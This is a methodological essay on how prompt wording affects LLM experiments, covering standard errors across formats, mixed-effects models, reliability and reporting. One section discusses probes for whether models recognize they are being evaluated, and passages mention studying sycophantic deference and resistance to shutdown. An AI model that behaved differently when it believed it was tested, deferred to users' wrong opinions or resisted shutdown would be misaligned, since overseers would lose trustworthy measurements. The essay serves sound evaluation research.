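|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% |
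| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% |

For lists of 20, the usual 95% margin of error is about ±4 points, but moving the question raised accuracy by 28 points. Ball and colleagues conclude that the usual margin is a lower bound on the real uncertainty. GPT-4 is obsolete, but the statistical argument applies to any model sensitive to wording.

If we take the length of the list as the treatment, the table also shows a treatment effect. Going from 10 words to 20 lowered accuracy by 40.8 percentage points with the question first and by 20.4 with the list first, but in log-odds the two falls are almost the same (2.16 and 2.18). Whether the treatment interacts with the format here depends on the scale, so a researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results.

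### What one format leaves out of the standard error

The best basic design is paired. Each item appears in the same format with and without the treatment, and the researcher subtracts one score from the other. For item i in format f, the difference is

D(i, f) = τ + a(f) + b(i) + e(i, f)

Here τ is the mean treatment effect over the populations of prompts and items. The treatment-by-format interaction, a(f), is the deviation of the effect in format f from that mean, and b(i) is the corresponding deviation for item i. The residual e(i, f) contains everything else, including chance variation between runs. Anything a format adds equally to both conditions cancels out.

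Suppose the researcher draws F formats and I items at random and uses each equally often, for a total of N pairs. The variance of her average difference is then

(variance of a)/F + (variance of b)/I + (variance of e)/N

The standard error is the square root of this sum. Suppose the standard deviations are 8 points for the formats, 20 for the items and 60 for the residual. The last two combine to about 63 points, which is ordinary for yes-or-no scores. With one run per prompt, every difference is −100, 0 or 100 points, and if two pairs in five differ, the standard deviation of the differences is about 63.

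With 500 items in one format, the standard error is

√(8²/1 + 20²/500 + 60²/500) = √(64 + 0.8 + 7.2) ≈ 8.5 points

The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the 500 differences by √500 and gives 2.8. It omits a(f) because a(f) is the same in all 500 differences and so does not affect their standard deviation. The table shows the three terms of the variance for this design and four others.

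| Design | Format term | Item term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 format, 500 items | 64 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| 1 format, 5,000 items | 64 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 8.0 |
| 20 formats, 25 different items in each | 3.2 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 3.3 |
| 20 formats, the same 25 items in all | 3.2 | 16 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| 100 formats, 5 different items in each | 0.64 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 2.9 |

Using ten times as many items reduces the standard error only from 8.5 to 8.0. Spreading the original 500 pairs over 20 formats reduces it to 3.3 with no extra model calls.

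Adding more items in one format can make false positives more common. Suppose the mean effect over the prompt population is zero. With 500 items, the usual test will give a significant result about 51% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 5,000 items, it will do so about 83% of the time, because the reported standard error falls to 0.9 while the true one hardly changes.

Repeated runs of each prompt don't solve the problem either, because they leave the format term at 64.

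### Dividing the items among the formats

With a fixed number of calls, giving each format its own random share of the items is better than running a few items in every format. The third and fourth designs in the table both use 500 pairs, but the fourth has only 25 items, so its item term is 20 times as large. Running all 500 items in all 20 formats takes 10,000 pairs and lowers the standard error to 2.1.

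She can also use fewer formats if she runs more pairs. With the same standard deviations, a standard error of 3 points requires 64 formats with 500 pairs but only 13 formats with 1,000 pairs, if each pair uses a different item. The second plan is cheaper if checking a new format takes an hour of someone's time and a call costs a fraction of a cent.

Formats that share parts reduce the standard error less than the same number of unrelated formats would. Suppose the researcher builds 20 formats by combining four phrasings of the instruction with five layouts, and the treatment effect varies only with the phrasing. The format term in the variance is then 64/4 instead of 64/20, and the standard error with 500 pairs is 4.9 instead of 3.3. She can avoid this loss by using a different phrasing in each of the 20 formats, or by drawing each part of each format independently from a long list.

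### Analysing the results

The simplest sound analysis takes the average difference within each format and treats those averages as the data. With 20 formats, the standard error is the standard deviation of the 20 averages divided by √20. The reasoning comes from *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026), which distinguishes the unit of observation, a single response, from the experimental unit, the smallest thing that the researcher samples or changes independently. In a study that varies prompts within one model, the experimental unit is the prompt condition. An analysis that treats every response as independent therefore counts repeated measurements of one unit as separate units, an error called *pseudoreplication*.

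Averaging by format works when each format has its own items. When every format uses the same items, the averages all contain the same b(i) terms, so the variation between them doesn't reflect how much the result would change with a different set of items. For the design with 25 shared items, this analysis would give a standard error of about 3.2, while the true standard error is 5.1.

A *mixed-effects model* deals with both cases. It is a regression that estimates the average effect of the treatment and, at the same time, how much scores and effects vary from format to format and from item to item. In the notation of the statistical language R, the researcher would write

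```
score ~ treatment + (1 + treatment | format)
                  + (1 + treatment | item)
```

The `1` inside each bracket is a *random intercept*, which lets some formats score higher than others in both conditions. The `treatment` term is a *random slope*, which lets the treatment effect differ between formats. For yes-or-no scores, a logistic version of the regression estimates effects in log-odds. If each item appears in only one format with one run per condition, the researcher has to drop the item's random slope, because nothing in the results distinguishes it from the residual.

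She must include the format's random slope. Pairing has already removed differences that affect both conditions equally, so a random intercept for format adds little protection. A regression with only intercepts assumes that the treatment has the same effect in every format, and its standard error is close to that from the usual formula. With 500 items in all 20 formats, its standard error would be about 0.6 points instead of 2.1. Lin's example code contains only random intercepts, but in the note beneath it Lin advises adding slopes when the condition varies within sessions or items, unless the software then fails to reach a solution.

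The random slope is also worth reporting. Suppose the researcher runs all 500 items in all 20 formats and estimates a mean effect of 12 points, with a standard deviation of 8 between formats. Her 95% interval for the mean effect runs from about 8 to 16 points. Someone who plans to deploy a single prompt needs the interval for the effect in one new format, which is much wider, from about −5 to 29. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the treatment lowers the score in about 7% of formats.

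### Why three or four formats are too few

To calculate a valid margin of error, the researcher has to estimate how much the treatment effect varies between formats, and a few formats give a very poor estimate. The table is calculated for an observed standard deviation between formats of 8 points. The middle column is the number she multiplies the standard error by to get the margin of error for a 95% interval when she analyzes averages by format.

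| Formats | Multiplier | True standard deviations consistent with an observed 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 4.2 to 50 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 4.5 to 30 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 5.5 to 15 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 6.1 to 12 |

The last column is calculated as if the effect in each format were known exactly, so real ranges are wider. In the earlier invented example with effects of 20, 0 and −10 points, this method gives a 95% interval for the mean effect from about −35 to 41 points. That interval is too wide to be useful, but the width is correct because three formats give little information about the population.

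Mixed-effects software can hide the problem by estimating the variation between formats as exactly zero. This happens when the format averages differ no more than noise within each format would make them differ. It can happen even with 20 formats if each has only 25 pairs. The noise in each format's average is then about 13 points, larger than the real variation of 8, and the estimate will be zero about one time in five. When the estimate is zero, the standard error is the same as the one from the usual formula. A researcher who gets an estimate of zero should compare the result with the simpler analysis of averages by format, which does not depend on separating the two sources of variation.

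Lin recommends about 20 or more clusters (groups of related responses) for stable estimates from a mixed-effects model. With fewer than five, Lin advises treating the results as descriptive, which means reporting what happened in each cluster without generalizing. Lin's clusters are language models, and the figures come from research on people. No single cutoff suits every design, but these figures are still a reasonable guide for formats. A researcher with four formats can report all four effects and state that the conclusion covers only those formats.

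### Reliability when the conclusion compares models

The formula so far concerns the effect of a treatment on one model. A researcher who wants to rank several models needs to know how much of the variation in their scores comes from real differences between them. She can estimate this with *generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational and psychological tests in 1972. In this theory, the thing being compared is the object of measurement (here the model), and each choice about how to measure it is a facet (here the prompt and the items). The researcher estimates a variance component for each facet and each interaction.

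From these it computes a coefficient of reliability. For a study that averages over k prompts and n sets of items, the coefficient is

Eρ² = M / (M + MP/k + MI/n + R/(kn))

where M is the variance between models, MP the variance of the interaction between model and prompt, MI that of the interaction between model and items, and R the residual variance. A coefficient near 1 means that another study with new prompts and items would rank the models in nearly the same order. A coefficient near 0 means that the new ranking would be almost unrelated to the old one. Prompts that raise or lower every model's score equally do not affect the ranking, so their variance does not appear.

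### A probe score that changed with its prompt

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applies this analysis to research on whether models recognize that they are being tested. The measurements come from a model's internal activations instead of its responses, but the design is still a prompt experiment. A researcher collects activations from prompts that announce an evaluation and from prompts that describe ordinary use. The difference between the two averages is a direction in activation space. The researcher then uses AUROC, the measure from *EvalDetectBench*, to check how well that direction separates other test prompts from real user requests. The score is the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 (the value for guessing) at any layer of the network.

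Two earlier studies used such scores to examine whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that scores rose with size across 15 models, while Manek (2026) found that they fell with size across 11. Both had to choose how to word their two kinds of prompt.

Noël wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to describe ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The task text inside the prompts was byte-identical. For the main analysis, Noël used four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and scored every direction on the same 400 items. The table shows three pairs that differ only in the description of ordinary use. Their shared evaluation prompt says that an oversight team is monitoring the session. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the model's size.

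| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind an app's programming interface | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using only the first pair would have concluded that awareness of testing grows with model size, while one using only the third would have concluded that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

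Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from the model. A study with one prompt pair and one set of items had a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited items would raise this only to 0.021, while unlimited prompt pairs, with the number of items held fixed, would raise it to 0.541. Adding prompt pairs helps more because the interaction between model and prompt pair was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and items. The models ranked differently under different prompts, and adding items doesn't average out those differences.

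Kendall's W, a simpler statistic, supports the same conclusion. It measures how closely several rankings match, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.066 for the rankings of the four models under the 36 pairs, compared with a median of 0.740 in simulated studies of the same shape where the models really differed.

Noël's recommended number of prompts depends on the assumptions. To reach the conventional reliability of 0.80, a study needs about 9 prompt pairs if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. Estimates from another model family, OLMo-2, give 10. A study needs 56 evaluation prompts if the calculation treats evaluation prompts and descriptions of ordinary use as separate facets. With the differences Noël measured between Qwen2.5 models, no number of prompts is enough unless the number of items also grows. Ten prompt pairs is therefore better treated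 as a minimum.

Separating the facets matters for the same reason as accounting for shared parts in a set of formats. An analysis that treated the 36 pairs as independent prompts gave a reliability of 0.629 for the whole design, while one that accounted for their six-by-six structure gave 0.257.

Choices in the analysis also changed the scores. Published descriptions of the method omit details such as which layers to include and which tokens to ignore. Noël wrote 12 versions that all fit the descriptions, and the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component. At one point, a change in a file's line endings reversed the sign of a main result.

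The scores also may not measure awareness of testing at all. The test prompts were multiple-choice questions and the others were real requests, so a simple classifier could separate them by their words alone (AUROC 0.993). When Noël randomly reversed the differences used to define a direction, the resulting directions still scored 70% to 116% of the published values for four models. Averaging over more prompts would make the scores more reliable but would not fix this problem.

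### How far Noël's results reach

The main analysis has only four models, so its estimates of the variance between models are very uncertain, and any correlation between size and score is extremely unstable. If scores were normally distributed and unrelated to size, every correlation from −1 to +1 would be equally likely. The wide range of correlations is therefore strong evidence that these four models have no consistent trend with size, but weak evidence about how much wording matters.

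The sign reversals need the same caution. For each of the six evaluation prompts, the correlation was positive with some descriptions of ordinary use and negative with others. Noël calculates that all six would show both signs about 83% of the time if every slope were random noise symmetric around zero. Better evidence that the slopes are not just noise comes from splitting the items in half. The 36 prompt pairs' slopes on one half correlated at 0.776 with their slopes on the other, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full set of items.

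This test shows that the slopes are not due to Noël's particular choice of items. It doesn't show that a prompt pair would produce the same trend in other models, because both halves used the same four models. If each model reacts to each wording in its own way, the slopes will repeat across items but won't predict the result for a fifth model.

Noël also discloses a change to the criterion for this claim. The first version required the signs to agree in 75% of cases, and the claim failed because they agreed in 70%. A later version included only the steepest slopes, and the claim passed. That change seemed reasonable at the time, but it reversed the result. The published claim relies on the correlation between slopes, with the threshold originally set for that correlation.

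Repeating the design on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2 again gave both positive and negative correlations. But the model accounted for 3.2% of the variance for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, compared with 0.8% for Qwen2.5, and OLMo-2 showed a positive trend on 83% of the prompt pairs. The Qwen2.5 figure therefore should not be generalised to all probe scores.

The prompts are a designed set, and Noël acknowledges that the size of their effect depends on the design. They also differ in more than format. An agent in the middle of a job and a person in a private chat are in different situations, which a model could reasonably represent differently. The 36 pairs are therefore versions of the treatment rather than equivalent formats of one prompt. The statistical consequences are the same as for formats, because the claim was about evaluation in general and each study had tested one version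 of it.

The experiment shows that wording can produce the disagreement between the two earlier studies, but not that it did. The studies tested mostly different models, which could also explain the disagreement. Chaudhary and colleagues found a positive trend that fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 when Noël corrected for choosing the best layer, but no one has yet run the check with reversed directions on their 15 models.

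### Cheaper ways to cover many prompts

With 100 formats and 1,000 items, running every item in every format takes 100,000 prompts, or 200,000 with both a treatment and a control. Three methods reduce the number of prompts needed, and each suits a different question.

A bandit search finds the extremes. The name comes from a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") to play. Sclar and colleagues treat each format as a machine and use a procedure called Thompson sampling:

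1. For each format, keep a probability distribution over its possible accuracy, based on the answers so far.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Test the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and update its distribution.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone, then spend the other half looking for the lowest accuracy in the same way.

A bandit search soon stops using calls on formats that look mediocre. Sclar and colleagues' search of 320 formats with GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average. A bandit search is useful for testing claims that a behavior never occurs or that an effect never changes sign, but not for estimating the mean effect, because most of the responses it collects come from extreme formats. A researcher searching for extreme treatment effects also has to adapt the first step, because the difference between two yes-or-no scores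 can be −1, 0 or 1.

PromptEval estimates the whole distribution of scores. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, borrowed the idea from educational testing, where different pupils can answer different questions and still receive comparable marks. Their method tests each prompt template on a small share of the items, chosen so that every template and every item gets about the same number of trials. It then fits a regression in which the probability of a correct answer depends on how good the template is, θ, and how hard the item is, β:

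P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

A template's estimated score combines the model's observed answers under that template with predictions for the items not tested with it. More elaborate versions also use features of the template's text, so that results from one template inform the estimates for similar ones.

On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues could estimate the distribution of scores across 100 templates with as many responses as it takes to run two to four templates in full. They could estimate the median accurately from 200 responses, but needed more for the best and worst few percent. They also tried 100 wordings of a judge's instructions, and the ranking of the four models being judged changed in 36% of them.

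The basic regression assumes that a good template helps equally with every item, once item difficulty is accounted for. This is doubtful for single items, because Sadrieh found that phrasing and example interact strongly, but the resulting errors may largely cancel in a template's average. For a causal experiment, a researcher could enter the treated and untreated versions of each format as separate templates and subtract their estimated scores. She should first check this method on a few formats that she has run in full, because errors that are small relative to the scores can be large relative to the difference between them.

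*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for choosing how many prompts to use. The researcher first chooses an acceptable error and a confidence level, for which the paper suggests one percentage point and 90%. She then defines the set of equivalent prompts and runs one inexpensive reference model on a large random sample of them, 100 in the paper's experiments. She draws many smaller samples of different sizes from those 100 and finds the smallest size at which at least 90% of the samples have an average score within one point of the average over all 100. She then uses that number of prompts for every model.

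The number of prompts needed differed between models and between benchmarks. On one benchmark, the variance of a model's score over prompts ranged from 0.0003 to 0.0051 across five models, or standard deviations of 1.7 to 7.1 points. By the standard formula, reaching the suggested precision takes about 8 prompts for the least sensitive of these models and about 138 for the most sensitive. An estimate from a reference model can therefore be too low for a more sensitive model. However, Lior and colleagues' estimate from a small Llama model was too high for its larger relative, which is the safer error.

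The procedure has two weaknesses. First, a sample close to the full 100 prompts must agree with the full average, because it contains almost the same prompts. The method can therefore never give an answer above 100, even where 138 prompts are necessary, and a result close to 100 is a sign that the reference sample was too small. Second, Lior and colleagues require the estimated variance to lie within 0.01 of the true one. Since the variances they found were about 0.005 at most, even an estimate of zero would meet this requirement. A researcher who cares about variation between prompts needs a stricter limit on the error in the variance, and one who cares about a treatment effect should run the whole procedure on paired differences instead of accuracy.

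### If the prompts are not a random sample

All of these calculations treat the formats as random draws from a population. A critic can object that they never are, because nobody has a list of all equivalent prompts and researchers write the ones that occur to them. On this view, the standard error describes an imaginary population and looks more rigorous than it is.

According to a presentation by Schuurman (2011), Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) raised a similar objection to Clark. They argued that experimenters often match words between conditions, or use the same words in both, instead of sampling them at random, and that this greatly reduces the bias Clark described. The paired design applies this remedy to prompts. But matching removes only what a format adds to both conditions. If the treatment's effect varies by format, the term a(f) remains however carefully the researcher matches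 the formats.

The objection is also weaker when a program generates the formats. If the researcher defines a grammar or a list of interchangeable parts and a computer draws from it, the formats are a random sample of what the program can produce, and the standard error is valid for that population. No formula can establish whether the program's formats resemble those of real users. The sampling weights are part of the population's definition. Lior and colleagues draw every prompt with equal probability, which is simple but unlikely to match how often people write each one.

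When someone chose the formats by hand, the critic is right that the population is vague. The researcher can then limit her claim to the formats she tested. This removes the format term from the variance, because that term reflects the uncertainty in generalizing to other formats. In the example with 500 pairs and 20 formats, the standard error falls from 3.3 to 2.8.

She can't use the smaller number to support the broader claim. Leaving out the format term means assuming that the treatment has exactly the same effect in every format, which is a much stronger assumption than expecting untested formats to vary about as much as the tested ones. She can test the weaker assumption by taking formats from another laboratory or from real users and checking whether the effects fall within the interval she predicted for a new format.

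## Reporting the result and judging someone else's

Another laboratory can test an effect in its own formats only if the first researcher reports exactly what she ran. Published studies often leave this out. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, cite a check of 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Eighteen used OpenAI models and came with code or data. Only five of those were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

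### What a report should contain

| What to report | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every prompt word for word, with its spaces and line breaks | Run the same prompts, and look for differences between the conditions besides the treatment |
| How the researcher made the formats, and when she fixed the set | Judge which prompt population the result covers, and whether early results could have influenced the choice |
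| Prompts she tried and dropped, with their results | Count how many chances she had to find an effect |
| Model version, provider, settings and dates | Tell a failed replication from a change in the model |
| Scoring rule and raw responses | Score the responses again with another rule |
| Number of items, runs per prompt, and unusable responses in each condition | Recalculate the margin of error, and see whether one condition lost more responses |
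| Treatment effect in each format | Find reversals, and average the effects with different weights |

The researcher should save the text that reaches the model, not just a template with empty slots, because the software that fills the slots may remove a space or add a system prompt. The provider also matters because several companies may run the same open model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that the model's capabilities can differ materially between providers.

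Baltes and colleagues suggest recording dropped prompts in a changelog that gives each revision and the reason for it. In a causal experiment, the log should also give the treatment effect each version produced. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the researcher rewrote a prompt because it was unclear or because it gave an unwelcome result.

### Choosing the summary numbers

The effects in each format can go in an appendix, but the main text should include a few numbers that summarize them. In the earlier example with 500 items in each of 20 formats, the mean effect was 12 points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 16 and a standard deviation of 8 between formats. Suppose the treatment was a user's wrong opinion, the outcome was agreement with it, and the effects ranged from −3 to 27 points, with 19 of the 20 positive.

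A mean effect doesn't show whether the effect reverses in some formats. A mean of 12 points could come from an effect of 12 points in every format, or from 27 points in half the formats and −3 in the other half. The report also has to say whether the interval includes variation between formats, since an interval that covers only variation between items looks the same. According to NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from the US standards agency, common ways of reporting benchmark results can fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

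The range shows the extremes, but it grows with the number of formats. If effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points, the expected range is about 25 points with 10 formats, 30 with 20 and 40 with 100. A comparison of studies with different numbers of formats should therefore use the standard deviation. Chance variation within each format inflates both measures, so the comparison also needs similar numbers of items and runs.

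The share of formats in which the effect keeps its sign shows how often the effect reverses, but an effect of half a point counts the same as one of 27 points. The share is also unreliable when effects are small. In this example, each format's estimate has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the −3 may not be a real reversal. Even if all 20 sampled formats had positive effects, up to 14% of the formats in the population could still have a negative effect (the upper 95% limit).

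The worst case a researcher finds depends on how hard she searched. The lowest effect among 20 random formats is a poor guide to what an adaptive search of several hundred would find. She should report the search method, the number of formats and calls, and a fresh measurement of the worst format. The international network recommends average accuracy for describing typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk, and a safety study may need both.

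### How trying prompts until one works produces findings

Suppose a treatment has no effect in any format. A researcher tests it in ten formats, each with its own items, at the 5% significance level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the probability of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If a researcher tests an effect that doesn't exist in 20 prompt formats, using a 5% significance threshold and independent tests, the probability of at least one significant result is 64%. If she uses the same items in every format, the tests are no longer independent and the probability is usually lower, but still more than 5%. Readers who see only the successful prompt will think she ran one test.

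She could correct for ten tests by requiring significance at the 0.5% level in each, which brings the overall probability of a false positive back to about 5%. But passing this stricter test would only show an effect in at least one format, not an average effect across formats.

Selection is even more misleading when the effect really varies between formats. In the earlier example, where effects varied around zero with a standard deviation of 8 points, the usual test on 500 items gave a significant result in about 51% of formats, and about half of those results were positive. A researcher who wants a positive effect and tries ten formats therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one significant positive result. A colleague who reruns the published prompt will probably see the effect again, because most of it is real in that format, so a successful replication with the same prompt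 doesn't rule out this kind of selection.

The researcher need not intend to mislead anyone. She expects an effect, sees none, suspects that the prompt was unclear and rewrites it. Each revision may be an improvement, but she would have left the prompt alone if it had given the expected answer. In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) call this "PARKing" ("Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes"). They conclude that researchers should mostly avoid using language models to analyze data. That advice doesn't help someone studying the model itself, but she can follow their recommendation to record the whole process of writing the prompts.

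Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) show in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* how much the choice of prompt can matter when the right answer is known. They asked models whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before language models were widely available to the public. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attributed none of the reviews to AI when given them one at a time, but 13 when given them in batches of ten. A researcher hoping to find AI-written reviews could have reported only the second result.

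### Preregistration and held-out prompts

In preregistration, a researcher publicly files her hypothesis, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. But if the model is already available, she can run the experiment privately first and then register the version that worked. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose that she register the experiment with a list of eligible future models and run it on the first of those models to be released.

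They tested this proposal with 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. In a second task, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and chose which day had fewer calories. The second day was the right answer about half the time. A configuration produced a false finding if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. False findings did not recur on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In a preregistered test on Grok 4.20, six of seven did not recur.

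Much of the diary result is probably due to chance. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. In the diary task, 76% of usable results were below the threshold, so a configuration that had produced a false finding on one model was hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next. This is good evidence that testing on a fresh model filters out chance findings, but weaker evidence about real format effects, which models may share. In the review task, for example, the basic batched prompt produced false findings on three consecutive models.

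The diary results also show why a report should count unusable responses. The highest rate, 62.90%, must be 39 of 62 usable responses, so the other 38 of the 100 were unusable.

Real effects were no harder to detect with this procedure than by repeating the test on the same model. The average wait for a new model from the four companies was about two weeks. But a result on a new model doesn't confirm a claim about the old one, and an experiment with one prompt still covers only one format.

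A researcher who wants to generalize her result to other prompt formats can hold some formats back. She might generate 40, use 20 to develop the experiment, and leave the other 20 unused until she has registered the analysis. A colleague could keep the second set. Or she could register the program that generates the second set and take its random seed from a number that doesn't exist yet, such as the result of a future lottery.

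The international network recommends, as a starting point, adjusting prompts on 70% to 80% of the items and computing the final score on the rest. Holding back the rest prevents a prompt that happens to suit particular questions from inflating the score, but the score still comes from a single prompt.

Thomas and colleagues argue that showing a result is stable across many analyses is not enough, and a researcher can indeed choose variants that favor her hypothesis. This objection is much weaker when she defines the prompt population in advance and a computer draws the formats from it.

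### What current guidance asks for

Baltes and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, revised their guidelines in June 2026. The guidelines separate requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"). The international network's guide is for outside organizations that run automated tests of models. Lin's 2026 workflow for psychology includes a checklist of the minimum to report for each stage of a study, and Thomas and colleagues provide a preregistration template.

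| Guidance | Main demands | Prompt variation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltes and colleagues | Must publish all prompts (with exceptions for confidentiality), model version, chosen settings and date. Should repeat runs and explain the choice among tested prompts. | One possible way to address doubts about generality | How many prompts to test, and results for each |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Record every prompt revision and discarded setting, run items several times, and report uncertainty | Revising prompts to measure a capability better | Tests with equivalent prompts |
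| Lin | Report exact prompts, raw responses, preregistration, stopping rule and deviations from the plan | Robustness checks across prompts, settings and models | How many prompts to test, and how to summarize the results |
| Thomas and colleagues | Register prompts, settings, exclusions and statistical tests before the model's release | No requirement | Tests with several formats |

Lin's checklist comes closest to what a causal claim needs. Baltes and colleagues cite the 76-point spread that Sclar and colleagues found as a reason to report prompts, but a study with a single prompt could meet all their requirements. For example, they require researchers who use a model to label data to discuss how sensitive the labels are to wording, but not to measure it.

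The network's guide mainly covers capability evaluations, where it makes sense to look for a prompt that works well. It doesn't cover evaluations of *propensity* (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way) or how to interpret results. Researchers who study deference or resistance to shutdown therefore need other guidance on how to evaluate models and interpret the results.

None of the four explicitly calls for reporting the treatment effect in each format or the share of formats in which it keeps its sign. A researcher can follow any of them and still publish a mean that hides the formats in which the effect reverses.

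Researchers also disagree about how much to disclose. Baltes and colleagues demand all prompts, and contrast this with guidelines for human-computer interaction by Navarro and colleagues (2026), who would disclose prompts selectively, depending on how central each is to the paper's claims. In a prompt experiment, both positions require disclosing every prompt, because all of them are central to the claims.

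### One result written three ways

Here is an overstated conclusion from the invented experiment with 20 formats:

> Language models defer to their users. When a user stated an opinion, agreement rose by 27 points (p < 0.001).

The number is correct, but it is the largest of 20 effects, and the first sentence generalizes from one model to all of them. A properly limited version would be:

> We asked Model M (version of March 3, 2026) 500 multiple-choice questions in English, using 20 prompt formats drawn at random from our published generator. Adding "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong, made the model choose X more often than adding a neutral sentence that mentioned X did. The average difference was 12 points (95% interval 8 to 16, including variation between formats). The difference ranged from −3 to 27 points across formats and was positive in 19 of them. We did not test other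 wordings of the opinion, longer conversations or other models.

The last sentence names specific gaps, much as ProtectionBench claims robustness only to the rewrites it tested. Another lab could draw new formats from the generator and check whether the average effect is similar. People often quote only the abstract, so it needs a short version of the result with the same limits: "Stating a wrong opinion raised Model M's agreement by 12 points on average across 20 formats."

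Some writers respond to prompt sensitivity by removing the content instead:

> User opinions may affect model responses in some contexts. Because models are sensitive to prompts, readers should interpret this result with caution.

This claim gives no direction or size for the effect and doesn't name the contexts. No later result could contradict it, and a developer couldn't use it to decide anything.

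### What a small team should do first

The international network says it is still an open question which steps an evaluator with few resources should put first. Cost suggests an order:

1. Save every prompt, response, model version and date, including those from pilot runs. This costs almost nothing, and the team can't recover the information once a company withdraws the model.
2. Spread the planned calls over more formats, which lowers the standard error at no extra cost in calls.
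3. Start with layouts and option orders, which a program can generate, then add paraphrases. If each paraphrase takes ten minutes to write and check, 20 of them take a little over three hours.
4. Read a few dozen responses from each condition and rescore them with a second rule.
5. Spend any remaining money on more items, held-out formats or a second model.

A team can postpone an adaptive search for the worst case unless it wants to claim that a behavior never occurs. It can also postpone repeating each prompt hundreds of times, which also uses energy, as Baltes and colleagues point out.

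### Reading a study that used one prompt

A reader can learn a good deal from a single-prompt study by asking a few questions:

- Do the treated and untreated prompts differ in anything besides the treatment, such as length or topic?
- How many prompts did the researchers try before this one, and what did those show?
- Could the scoring rule misread more responses in one condition than in the other?
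- Does the margin of error cover anything besides the choice of items?
- Does the conclusion name the model, date and wording, or does it speak of language models in general?
- Is the model still available? If so, a few more formats would cost little.

Baltes and colleagues recommend that reviewers treat missing prompts or settings as a reason to request a revision, and rarely as a reason to reject a paper. They also advise against asking authors to justify every word of a prompt. A reviewer could treat an untested format similarly, by asking for tests of more formats if the model is still available, or for a narrower claim if it isn't.

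A reader can also calculate how much the effect would have to vary between formats before the result became doubtful. If the study reports an effect d with a standard error s that covers only items and runs, a 95% interval that also covers formats will reach zero when the standard deviation between formats is

√((d / 1.96)² − s²)

Suppose a study using one prompt finds an effect of 12 points with a standard error of 2.8. If the effect's standard deviation across prompts is more than about 5.4 points, the 95% interval for the average effect includes zero. If similar experiments have found a standard deviation of 8 points, the study is weak evidence for a positive average effect. For an effect of 40 points with the same standard error, the threshold is about 20 points, so the conclusion could hold despite much more variation. The calculation assumes that the researchers didn't choose the prompt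 for its result.

Sometimes nobody can run the missing check. In *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, Ong (2024) warns that companies regularly update their models and that researchers can lose access to them without notice. He also points out that a model's success at a task proves that its kind of training is sufficient for the ability, but a failure proves little because a later model may succeed. Similarly, an old transcript can show that a model was capable of a behavior, but a failure with one prompt doesn't show that the model would have failed with another.

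A study without a robustness check across prompt formats still establishes what the model did with the tested prompt at that time, provided the transcripts survive and the scoring was sound. If the two conditions differed only in the treatment, it also establishes the effect of that change in wording within the tested format. The missing check limits the claim to that format, but it isn't evidence that the effect was an artifact.

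Running the old prompts in several formats on a still-available model of similar age and size would show how much such effects typically vary. That would be indirect evidence about the lost model and could supply the standard deviation for the calculation above. Baltes and colleagues recommend including a model with downloadable weights in the original study where possible, so that later researchers can rerun at least part of it on the same model.
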